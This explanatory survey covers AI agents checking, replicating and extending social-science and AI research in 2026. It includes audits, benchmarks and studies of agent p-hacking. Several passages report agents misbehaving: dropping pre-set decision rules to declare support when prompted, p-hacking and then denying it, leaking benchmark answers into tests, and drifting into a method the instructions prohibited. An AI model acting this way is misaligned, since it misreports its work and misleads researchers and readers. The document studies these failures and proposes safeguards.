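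Detection also depends on the kind of error. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. In an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution as *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), Toda reports that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes built counterexamples and corrected proofs. Four papers are a small sample, and the test was run by June, before the 99% result.

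A checker can raise few false alarms if it looks for a common problem and must provide evidence for each finding. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, which looks for places where a machine learning paper and its code disagree. It reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, after a separate pass had tried to refute each one. About half came with a small program that demonstrates the problem. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial, so 90% were both right and worth raising. But most of the discrepancies concerned incomplete code or a description that didn't match the code, and a finding of this kind can be accurate even when the paper's conclusion is true.

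### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In late October 2026, an argument over an automated audit reached the general public. An anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, listed 2,035 problems in 138 papers by the two Berkeley economists, whose estimates of growing inequality underlie many proposals to tax wealth. It rated 147 of the problems serious enough to change a headline number and found at least one of these in 69% of the papers. On 28 October the economist Tyler Cowen publicised the audit in a blog post of the same title, and Elon Musk spread it further.

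Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent then tried to refute each finding, dropped those that did not hold up and graded the rest. It also looked for problems both auditors had missed.

Two auditors help only if they make different mistakes. In the invented example above, counting only the claims that both agents flagged would raise the share of correct flags from 32% to 81% if the agents' errors were independent. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well raise the same false alarms. The audit was also not limited to problems that both models had found.

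Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires' wealth. Voters rejected the tax. According to a summary of his reply in El Espectador's column *Proposición 40*, Zucman argued that many of the "errors" are choices of method, that other economists had already debated the papers, and that later research had improved on them. The column also reports that Jason Furman of Harvard used AI to check the audit and found that the audit was itself biased.

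The audit supports Zucman's point about method. It classes 53 of the 147 serious problems as defects and 94 as contested choices, and it reports that no finding overturned a paper's core result outright. One of its lesser complaints is an example of a contested choice. Saez and Zucman count the whole corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Economists have reasons for either assumption, and rerunning the code can't show which is right. Another complaint, closer to an ordinary flaw, is that a study of Danish pensioners measures savings on 31 December, when their bank balances are lowest because a yearly payment arrives in January.

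Of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it should. That could reflect the authors' bias, but it could also reflect the method. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the headline claim, and agents looking for weaknesses in a claim will mostly find reasons to think it is overstated. Running the same audit on papers by economists with other politics would help separate the two explanations.

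A rough comparison comes from an *Economist* article that Hindustan Times ran as *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* The checking company Refine used several models to check 100 randomly chosen 2026 papers from the top five economics journals. It flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, compared with about 15 per paper for Saez and Zucman. The total number of problems is therefore weak evidence about their work. After a person had looked over the serious cases, Refine found a grave error in only one paper in ten, compared with the audit's 69%. Counting only the 53 defects, the audit's share would be at most 38%. The rest of the gap could be because Saez and Zucman's papers are worse or because the audit had a lower threshold for "serious".

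#### Cheap checking

Roger Pielke Jr., who writes about science policy and climate, took no side on inequality but argued that the episode shows how much easier it has become to check research. He thinks a well-written paper already works as a detailed prompt, since it states the question, data, methods and results. Earlier in 2026 he used Claude Code to replicate his own 1999 paper on hurricane damage and the Pacific climate cycle, and confirmed its finding that losses are higher in La Niña years. With updated data and definitions, the count of La Niña years between 1925 and 1997 was 23 instead of 22. A checker who didn't know about the updates might have reported an error.

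Pielke expects many more replications, which will turn up both genuine errors and false claims of error. Producing a list of errors now takes much less work than answering one. If Saez and Zucman needed an hour to answer each of the 2,035 problems, a full reply would take one person about a year of full-time work.

Pielke's remedy is for replicators to open their own work to checking, and he objected that the anonymous audit came without code or data. He published both with his next replication, *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, which examines a study by Callahan and Mankin that blames fossil fuel companies for $28 trillion in losses from extreme heat. Using their data and code, he found that the total changes to $43 trillion if temperatures are in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion if they are in Kelvin. Losses can't depend on the temperature scale, so if his calculation is right, the method is flawed.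 He reports three more errors, and correcting one of them raises the losses to $39 trillion. With all four corrected, the results range from a loss of $2 trillion to a gain of $5 trillion. Pielke wants the journals to retract the study and has offered to publish Callahan and Mankin's reply. They can rerun his calculation before they answer, which Saez and Zucman could not do with the audit of their work.

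## Extending a published study with new data or new choices

An agent that extends a published study can check its starting point by reproducing the original numbers. It then has no published answer to compare with its results for the extension, and it has to make choices that a replicator mostly takes from the original study, such as where to look for later data and which of several estimates to report.

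### Hall's vote-by-mail paper

On 3 January 2026 the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall released a paper that Claude Code had produced almost entirely. It extends a 2020 study in which Hall and three colleagues examined universal vote-by-mail, a policy of mailing every registered voter a ballot. Counties in California, Utah and Washington adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare counties that had switched with counties that hadn't. They found that the policy raised turnout by about two percentage points and barely changed the Democrats' share of the vote.

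Hall described the steps in an interview with Grossmann (2026), published as *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*. He first gave the Claude chatbot the old paper and its replication files and asked for a plan. Claude wrote a long instruction file that included the analyses to run, the Python packages to use and web addresses for some of the data. Hall put the file in a new folder and started Claude Code, which reran the original analysis, confirmed that the numbers matched and asked whether to continue. Hall did little more than say yes after each stage while the agent collected election results for 2020 to 2024, updated the list of counties, ran the regressions and wrote the paper. This took less than an hour, and Hall roughly guessed that the same work would take 100 hours by hand.

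Hall contributed more than those short replies suggest. He chose a question he knew thoroughly, with a tested design and well-organised public data, and he told Grossmann that this was close to a best case. He also supplied a standing list of rules from earlier projects, such as testing all code before reporting it finished.

Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then rebuilt the extension by hand. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, Straus and Hall (2026) report that Claude had reproduced the original estimates exactly. It had also correctly dated the policy in 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted it under a state law, the Voter's Choice Act. It put the thirtieth, Imperial County, in 2024 instead of 2025, a mistake Straus also made at first because the official website was confusing. Claude's most serious omission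 was the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. These gaps had little effect on the estimates, shown here in percentage points for the model that lets each county follow its own curved trend:

| Estimated effect on | Original, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, to 2024 | Straus, all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
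| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The last column comes from a problem that Claude never raised. In 2020 California began sending ballots to all voters, including those in counties that had not adopted the Voter's Choice Act. Claude kept the old definition of the policy, which counts only counties under the Act. If every California county is counted from 2020, the estimated effect on the Democratic share is three times Claude's figure. The design also stops working for later elections, because no county in the three states is left without the policy for comparison. Hall thought most research assistants would have made the same choice, but an exceptional one would have pointed out the new law.

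Claude did worst on the new analyses that the instructions called for. One was to test whether the policy's effects had changed after 2018, which Claude skipped. When Straus ran that comparison, the estimated effect on the Democratic share was between 0.9 and 1.9 points lower after 2018, depending on how the model handled county trends. Claude instead compared counties by the year they adopted the policy, using only presidential elections for vote share. In another analysis, Claude wrote that it had left out counties that never adopted the policy, but its code took extra steps to include them. Claude also kept poor records of how it had collected the data, which made the audit harder.

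Hall asked other AI models to review the paper, and none noticed the missing elections or the error about Imperial County. He had given them only general instructions, so more specific ones might have worked. The audit covers a single paper from January 2026, and one of its authors ran the experiment. But Straus and Hall published the errors in detail, and the pattern is plausible. Claude was accurate where it could follow the old study and weaker where it had to decide for itself.

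### Finding new data

Hall's instructions told Claude where to find some of the data. *ReplicatorBench* tests what happens when an agent has to search for new data by itself. Its 39 cases come from SCORE, the programme that replicated claims from the social and behavioural sciences, so each has a human replication to compare with. The work has three stages:

1. In extraction, the agent reads the paper, records the claim, methods and results, and searches the web for new data.
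2. In generation, it writes a plan in advance, prepares the software and runs the analysis.
3. In interpretation, it decides whether the new result meets a criterion fixed beforehand, usually a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

A language model grades 3,128 checkpoints across these stages, mostly against the human teams' records. The human replications met the criterion in 20 cases and missed it in 19, so an agent can't score well by always confirming the paper.

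The search for data was by far the weakest part. The benchmark tests it on 19 studies whose new data are available online. For 12 of them, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources the human team had used, but it found all the necessary sources for only three (16%). Most of the links it returned did not lead to these sources. A paper may name a survey without saying which later wave includes the same questions, and a study may need several compatible sources.

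After this search, the benchmark supplies the right data, so the later stages don't depend on what the agent found. GPT-5 then scored 95% for running the analysis and 91% for interpreting it, and it reached the same verdict as the human team in 30 of the 39 cases (77%). It would probably have done much worse if it had needed to use the data it found itself.

The search score may somewhat understate how well agents find data, because the grader accepts only the human team's sources and gives no credit for a different but suitable dataset. Newer models may also search better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. But about half of the 39 papers report experiments, and getting new data for those requires recruiting new participants, which better web search cannot do.

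### Many analysts, one dataset

An extension can also keep the data and change the analysis. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025) measured how much such choices matter by having 146 teams estimate how DACA, a US immigration programme, affected full-time work among the immigrants it covered. DACA protects some people who arrived as children from deportation and lets them work legally. Each team did the task three times: first with few restrictions, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with data that the organisers had cleaned.

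The middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round and 4.0 in the second. This spread fell to 2.4 only when every team used the same cleaned data. Decisions about whom to include and how to define variables seem to have mattered at least as much as the statistical design.

Serafin Grundl of the Federal Reserve later gave the same three tasks to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Grundl's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, reports that agents and humans reached similar median estimates but that humans produced more extreme estimates. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) reports that the agents' estimates also varied considerably, and that repeated runs of the same model could produce both positive and negative estimates of the effect.

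Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on full-time work, so similar medians don't show that either group was right. Fewer extreme estimates may mean fewer mistakes, but they may also arise because copies of one model tend to make the same choices, including any mistaken ones.

Grundl also had three language models compare the submissions in 300 groups, each with one human entry and one from each agent. All three reviewers ranked GPT-5.4 first on average, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6 and the humans. Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, also had entries in the comparison, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none and produced the same order. Favouritism towards a model's own work therefore can't explain the whole result. The reviewers may still be biased towards the way language models write reports and code, and the models that reviewed Hall's paper had missed real errors.

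*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 150 Claude agents used the same data to test hypotheses about trends in US stock trading. For some hypotheses, a single choice, such as how to measure trading volume, accounted for up to 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Written reviews from other AI agents hardly reduced the disagreement. It fell sharply when the agents saw the five highest-rated papers, but only because they copied them, not because they had learned anything new about the stock market. Agreement among agents that have seen one another's work is therefore poor evidence that their findings are correct.

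### From estimates to a verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined separately how agents choose an analysis and how they interpret its estimates. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each carried out a whole study 20 times on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as unemployment benefits. Earlier, 73 human teams had studied this question with one set of survey data.

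With neutral instructions, the agents mostly agreed with the human teams. Claude Code tried about 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, while 8 of 72 human teams had done so.

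Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to act as researchers who believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely changed. The number of supportive verdicts rose only to 5 for Claude Code and 4 for Codex, which could easily be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams.

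Telling the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis had a much larger effect. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. But the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex declared support in 5 runs, up from 3.

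Claude Code could reach those verdicts with ordinary estimates by emphasising the significantly negative ones and playing down the rest. Even with neutral instructions, a typical run contained about ten significantly negative estimates among its 53. Claude Code also committed to a rule in advance less often. With neutral instructions, half of its conclusions quoted a rule from its own plan, such as requiring a significant negative effect in at least four of six outcomes. With the new instruction, only 2 of 20 did. Twelve plans contained no criterion at all, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. In another run, Claude Code saw the results and then introduced a rule that counted how many estimates pointed in the expected direction.

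Claude Code was following its instructions, so this experiment doesn't show that it would distort a conclusion unprompted. But readers who see the conclusion without the prompt could be misled, and someone who checked only the estimates would also have missed the change. A researcher can guard against this by writing the decision rule before the agent sees the data and having ordinary software apply it.

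### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means running many analyses and presenting only those with attractive results. The numbers need not be fabricated, and the code behind every reported figure may run correctly. But a significance test assumes that the analyst chose it before seeing the results.

Suppose that no real effect exists. A test at significance level α will wrongly report one with probability α, so it gives the right answer with probability 1 − α. If an analyst runs m independent tests, all of them are right with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

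1 − (1 − α)^m

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It is 23% with five tests and 92% with fifty. Different specifications run on the same data are rarely independent because they share most of their observations, so the real chance is lower than the formula gives, though still above 5%.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Nine variables already make 36 pairs. If those 36 tests were independent and none of the variables were related, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 50%.

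*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured the problem with simulated data in which every true effect was zero. An agent that chose its test in advance would find a significant effect about 5% of the time. Four frontier agents, when asked for a compelling finding, reported a significant one at rates from 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98%. GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%. By the formula above, an analyst would need about 15 independent tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

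That request encourages a search, but agents can also select results while trying not to. In a test with the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis to report when the result was significant. Other agents didn't select at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time when given data from a famous minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result. Some agents that selected strongly denied it, so users can't rely on an agent's own account. Some also adjusted their p-values for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

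Users may also press an agent for a particular result. Hall told Grossmann that models trained to please could be dangerous in the hands of someone who wants statistical significance. He and five colleagues tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026). The agents generally resisted open pressure to search through analyses until one was significant ("p-hacking"), but complied when the request looked like legitimate statistical work. Their refusals are therefore a weak safeguard against a user who is determined to p-hack, or one who asks for it without realising.

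#### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction that would be impossible with human researchers, who can't forget what they have seen. They reset the agent, run it again on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate a selection multiplier:

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the original) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

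If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1. When no effect exists, a valid test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less 3% of the time. If an agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis in those cases (λ = 2), 6% of the analyses it chooses will have a p-value that low. A reported p-value of 0.03 should then count as 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

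This method requires many runs of the agent, and the user must choose the prompt before seeing any results. A user who rewords the prompt after each disappointing answer is selecting among results in a way that replaying the agent can't detect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) introduces another check, the agentic bootstrap, which varies the prompt and compares the agent's finding with the alternatives that result.

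### Testing on data the agent never saw

A simpler safeguard is to keep some data away from the agent and test its final choice on them once. Shin (2026) tried this in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, on a problem that Diebold and Shin had left open in an earlier paper. That earlier paper combined 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one, using a method with two adjustable settings. Diebold and Shin showed that the method could beat a simple average of the forecasts if the settings were chosen with hindsight, but they had no rule for choosing them in real time. Shin asked Claude Code to find one.

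The set-up uses four files: the instructions, a script that the agent may edit, a scoring program that it may not change, and a log of every attempt, including the failures. The agent edits the script, the program scores it, and the agent keeps the change only if the score improves. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total, using data up to the end of 2016. Shin collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, and then scored each final script on that data.

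The table shows each script's typical forecast error (the root mean square error) divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Attempts | Data used in the search | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

On the data used in the search, Run 3 looked better than Run 1, but on the later data it did worse than the simple average. Run 2's error was almost half that of the simple average during the search but only 19% lower afterwards. Even the two successes are uncertain, because 36 quarters are too few to rule out chance. If Shin now recommended Run 2 because it did best on the later data, that choice would also be selective and need another test.

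The agent also drifted from the task, according to the log. Its instructions prohibited combining the original method with others, but also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. In Run 2 it moved from choosing the two settings to building a different way of combining forecasts, based on ranking the forecasters. The most accurate script therefore doesn't answer Shin's question. Someone who saw only the final scores could have missed this.

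Even when data are kept out of the agent's folder, Claude may have learned from its training data how the euro area grew after 2016, including the collapse during the pandemic, so Shin treats the later results as a guardrail, not proof. Data that don't exist yet avoid this problem. Hall suggested to Grossmann that election studies could have an agent add the results of each new election and rerun the analysis, since nobody can search through votes not yet cast.

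## Choosing a question, and telling new from familiar

An agent that replicates a study starts with a question that the data can answer, a design that worked, and a number to compare with its own. An extension such as Hall's vote-by-mail paper keeps most of this. An agent producing an original study has none of it, so it has to find a question, work out whether the available data can answer it, and judge the result without knowing what it should be. It also has to find out whether somebody has already answered the question.

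### Errors that a replication would expose

The missing number matters most when the code is wrong. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes AI agents, run by 35 laboratories, that wrote studies on a shared server and reviewed one another's work between August and November 2026. An agent editing their journal warned that the code in three submissions didn't match the claims. Another agent then checked its own submission and found that answers from the benchmark had leaked into its test. Its accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, and the lower figure was not statistically significant.

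Suppose another team had already published the correct figure of 64.6%. If an agent had replicated their study and made the same mistake, its result would have been 27 points too high, and that gap would have been a good reason to look for a fault. In the new study, nothing contradicted the 91.7%, and it looked like a strong result. The agent found the leak only because of a warning about other papers.

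Errors that make a new study's results look exciting are especially likely to go uncorrected, because researchers usually check their code after a disappointing result but have less reason to after an exciting one. For example, some of the 936 agents plotted thousands of error messages from a service that was limiting their requests, and presented the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Researchers doing original work have partial substitutes for a published answer. They can reproduce a known baseline before adding anything new, or run the code on simulated data where they set the true effect. They can also repeat the analysis where no effect should exist. For example, if a model still scores well with the questions blanked out, the answers are probably leaking. These tests can find faults in the code, but they don't show whether the question was worth asking.

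Null results are also harder to interpret in a new study. Replicators know the size of the original effect and can calculate how much data they need to detect it. In a new study, a null result may mean there is no effect, there is too little data or the code is faulty. The 936 agents often ignored the last two possibilities. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. An original researcher must also recognise when a design isn't working, and agents have been poor at abandoning weak approaches, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

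### Kinds of novelty

Calling a study "new" can mean several things. The table applies five of these meanings to research on universal vote-by-mail, the subject of Hall's paper.

| What is new | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Calling the policy "default ballot delivery" | A search by meaning, not by phrase |
| Combination | Adding a known measure of rejected ballots to the known county comparison | A search for earlier work that joins the two |
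| Data | Adding the elections of 2020 to 2024 | A search for others who used these data for this question |
| Method | A way to estimate the effect once every county has adopted the policy | A specialist who would recognise an equivalent method |
| Finding | Showing that the policy's effect on party shares changed after 2018 | A search, and a check that the result is correct |

A literature search can refute a claim of novelty by finding one earlier paper with the same idea, but finding none doesn't establish novelty, because the search may have missed a paper that uses other terms, is in another language or is behind a paywall. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what "new" should mean when part of the literature is closed to the agents doing the search. They gave groups of agents a field to work in but no ideas, and within weeks had more results than they could check for novelty themselves.

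A clean search still counts for something, and how much depends on the quality of the search. Let p be the probability, before searching, that someone has already published the idea, and s the probability that the search would find the earlier work if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the idea is old is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If half of an agent's ideas are old and the search finds 80% of earlier work, about 17% of the ideas that pass are old. If new wording cuts the search's success to 40%, the figure rises to 38%. This is a practical problem because language models reword easily. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts looked for plagiarism in research proposals written by language models and found a significant amount. Automated detectors were inadequate, and some of the borrowed ideas had passed several layers of filtering and expert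 review.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

The best-known evidence that models can have new ideas is a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to each write a research idea, and built an agent to propose ideas on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide their origin. According to New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*, 79 experts then wrote 298 blind reviews. On average, they rated the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84 (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

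That paper also reports weaknesses. Only about 200 of the 4,000 generated ideas were distinct, and reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* also used the proposal-generating code that Si released, so disguised borrowing may explain some of the high ratings.

A follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from the first study, 24 of them from the agent (based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 19 from experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing whose idea each one was. Both sets of scores are out of 10:

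| | Expert idea, before | Expert idea, after | AI idea, before | AI idea, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures, and the ideas lost their lead. They ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

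The drop in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, since the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work and the later ones saw the results. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the method stayed the same and was just as new after the experiments as before. The change of reviewers doesn't seem to explain it, since the experts' ideas also got new reviewers and kept their novelty score. The first novelty ratings of the AI ideas therefore probably reflected how promising the ideas sounded as well as how new they were.

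Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the execution test with a 2026 model. *IdeaTaste* (2026), published in November, has newer results for proposals judged before any experiments are run. It includes four models released that year, and human reviewers scored the agents' proposals below human ones on most measures, so the lead that models had in 2024 did not hold up in this later test. But the reviewers also had to guess which proposals were AI-generated, and any dislike of text that seemed machine-written could have lowered the agents' scores.

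### Asking the scientists whose work it is

Both of those studies concern AI research, where experiments are quick and ideas are plentiful. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a language model to extract each paper's central puzzle and its context, but not the authors' hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose hypotheses for the puzzle and asked the paper's authors to rate five of them. The 6,749 scientists who responded, about one for every 18 papers, provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

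The authors were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Willingness to adopt an idea was 0.31 points higher for each additional point in its rated probability of being true, and 0.12 points higher for each additional point in its rated novelty. Low interest from an expert is thus weak evidence that an idea is bad. The survey can't show that people have better ideas than models, because the authors rated only machine-written hypotheses.

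Comparing the text of the hypotheses gave a clearer result. Models without a reasoning step proposed similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed more varied ones. But all 26 models were less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect on a disease. Proposing a good one requires knowing what researchers in the field expect, because the absence of an effect is interesting only if they thought there was one. Bao and colleagues suggest that models have seldom seen such reasoning because scientists publish few null results.

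Incentives can affect whether agents report negative results. The 936 agents got the same credit for negative results as for positive ones, and only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. However, reporting that a hypothesis failed is easier than predicting that it will fail.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Reading thousands of ideas takes experts a long time, so many studies use a language model to rate novelty instead. Bao and colleagues compared ratings from three 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those from their scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The models gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale.

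When language models misjudge novelty, they tend to favour machine-written work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that language models consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, and preferred them even more strongly when comparing them directly with questions from real papers. Human experts disagreed. Many of the generated questions were narrow or stayed close to their source, which the models often missed unless explicitly asked about it. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5, tend to avoid the verdict "not novel".

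In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing which idea in each pair had been validated as novel and which a model had generated. The expert picked the validated idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 had picked the generated idea in 25 of the pairs. Most of the pairs were included because the judge had got them wrong, so they don't show how often it errs. But an agent that screens its own ideas with such a judge will probably keep many that a specialist would reject.

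A model trained on experts' ratings can judge novelty better. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on part of their survey, and it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two biology ideas an author would find more novel. Human peer reviewers agree on the better of two conference papers about 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

### How widely agents explore

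A set of ideas can also be narrow even if each one looks new. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured this with 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They gave an agent five related papers and asked it for a new research idea, repeating this with five agent designs and five models. Four models were open-weight, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-5.4.

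A separate model converted each idea into a vector, e, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The breadth of n ideas is the average distance between all pairs:

breadth = average of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) over all pairs i ≠ j

The agents' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, which was 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers in the same research areas. Mathematics was the only field where the agents' ideas weren't narrower. A stronger model didn't help, since GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models. The agents' ideas were also closer to their five starting papers, with an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those papers.

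The way the study measured both gaps may explain part of them. Each agent combined five papers into one idea, while the human papers in the breadth comparison were drawn from those starting papers. A combination naturally lies nearer the middle of a field than the papers that go into it. A later paper may also cite one of the five only in passing while working on something different.

Tang and Yang also used a language model to split each idea into a research question and a method. Only 10.5% of the questions were absent from the five starting papers, compared with 90.4% of the methods. A method absent from those five papers may still appear elsewhere, so far fewer than 90% of the methods may be new to science. The low figure for questions is more informative, because the agents rarely produced a new question even by this lenient standard and with instructions to be original. New questions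 were more common in sociology and business.

An agent's choice of research question can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a coding agent choose its own question by looking for problems in other fields that recent technology might address. Over 13 trial runs, the agent's topics shifted sharply when Fujimura reworded the description of the research area, which was only a sentence or two long. After seeing what these wordings produced, Fujimura settled on one general area, a new technology applied to a societal problem. In five final runs, the agent went from choosing a question to a revised paper with no research input from a person beyond this choice of area, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop standard.

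### Crowded and empty parts of economics

If agents depend on patterns in existing research, they should do better work where there is more of it. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) tested this on papers from Project APE, in which agents write economic policy studies that compete with published human papers in a tournament. The sample has 981 papers by agents and 41 by humans.

To measure how crowded a paper's topic is, Zampa compared its abstract with about 1.67 million economics abstracts and found the 100 most similar. The support score of paper i is

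Sᵢ = (1/100) × sum over the 100 neighbours j of exp((sᵢⱼ − 1) / τ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two abstracts (1 if they are identical in meaning) and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity declines. With τ = 0.10, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum and one with 0.7 adds only 0.05, so a high score requires many very similar papers.

For the agents' papers, an increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Elo is the rating system used in chess, and on its usual scale a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of matches. For human papers, the increase was 11 points (95% confidence interval −34 to 56). Human papers were rated 480 points higher than the agents' on average, so moving to a more crowded topic would close little of the gap.

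The judge in this tournament was also a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and it may rate familiar topics higher, although it was instructed to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom. Zampa argues that a biased judge should have favoured familiar human papers too. But with 41 human papers, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out such a bias, and on the Elo measure the difference between the two groups could itself be due to chance. The result is consistent with the idea that agents work best on familiar topics, but does not establish it.

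### What 936 agents added

The largest comparison of whole studies comes from the experiment with 936 agents, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints. The agents chose the hypotheses and designs within broad topics and budgets set by people. Each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication. Most of their experiments trained or examined small language models.

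Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matching human preprints, without seeing who had written them. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores out of 10:

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
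| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents also scored higher on clarity, according to Times Higher Education. Their overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

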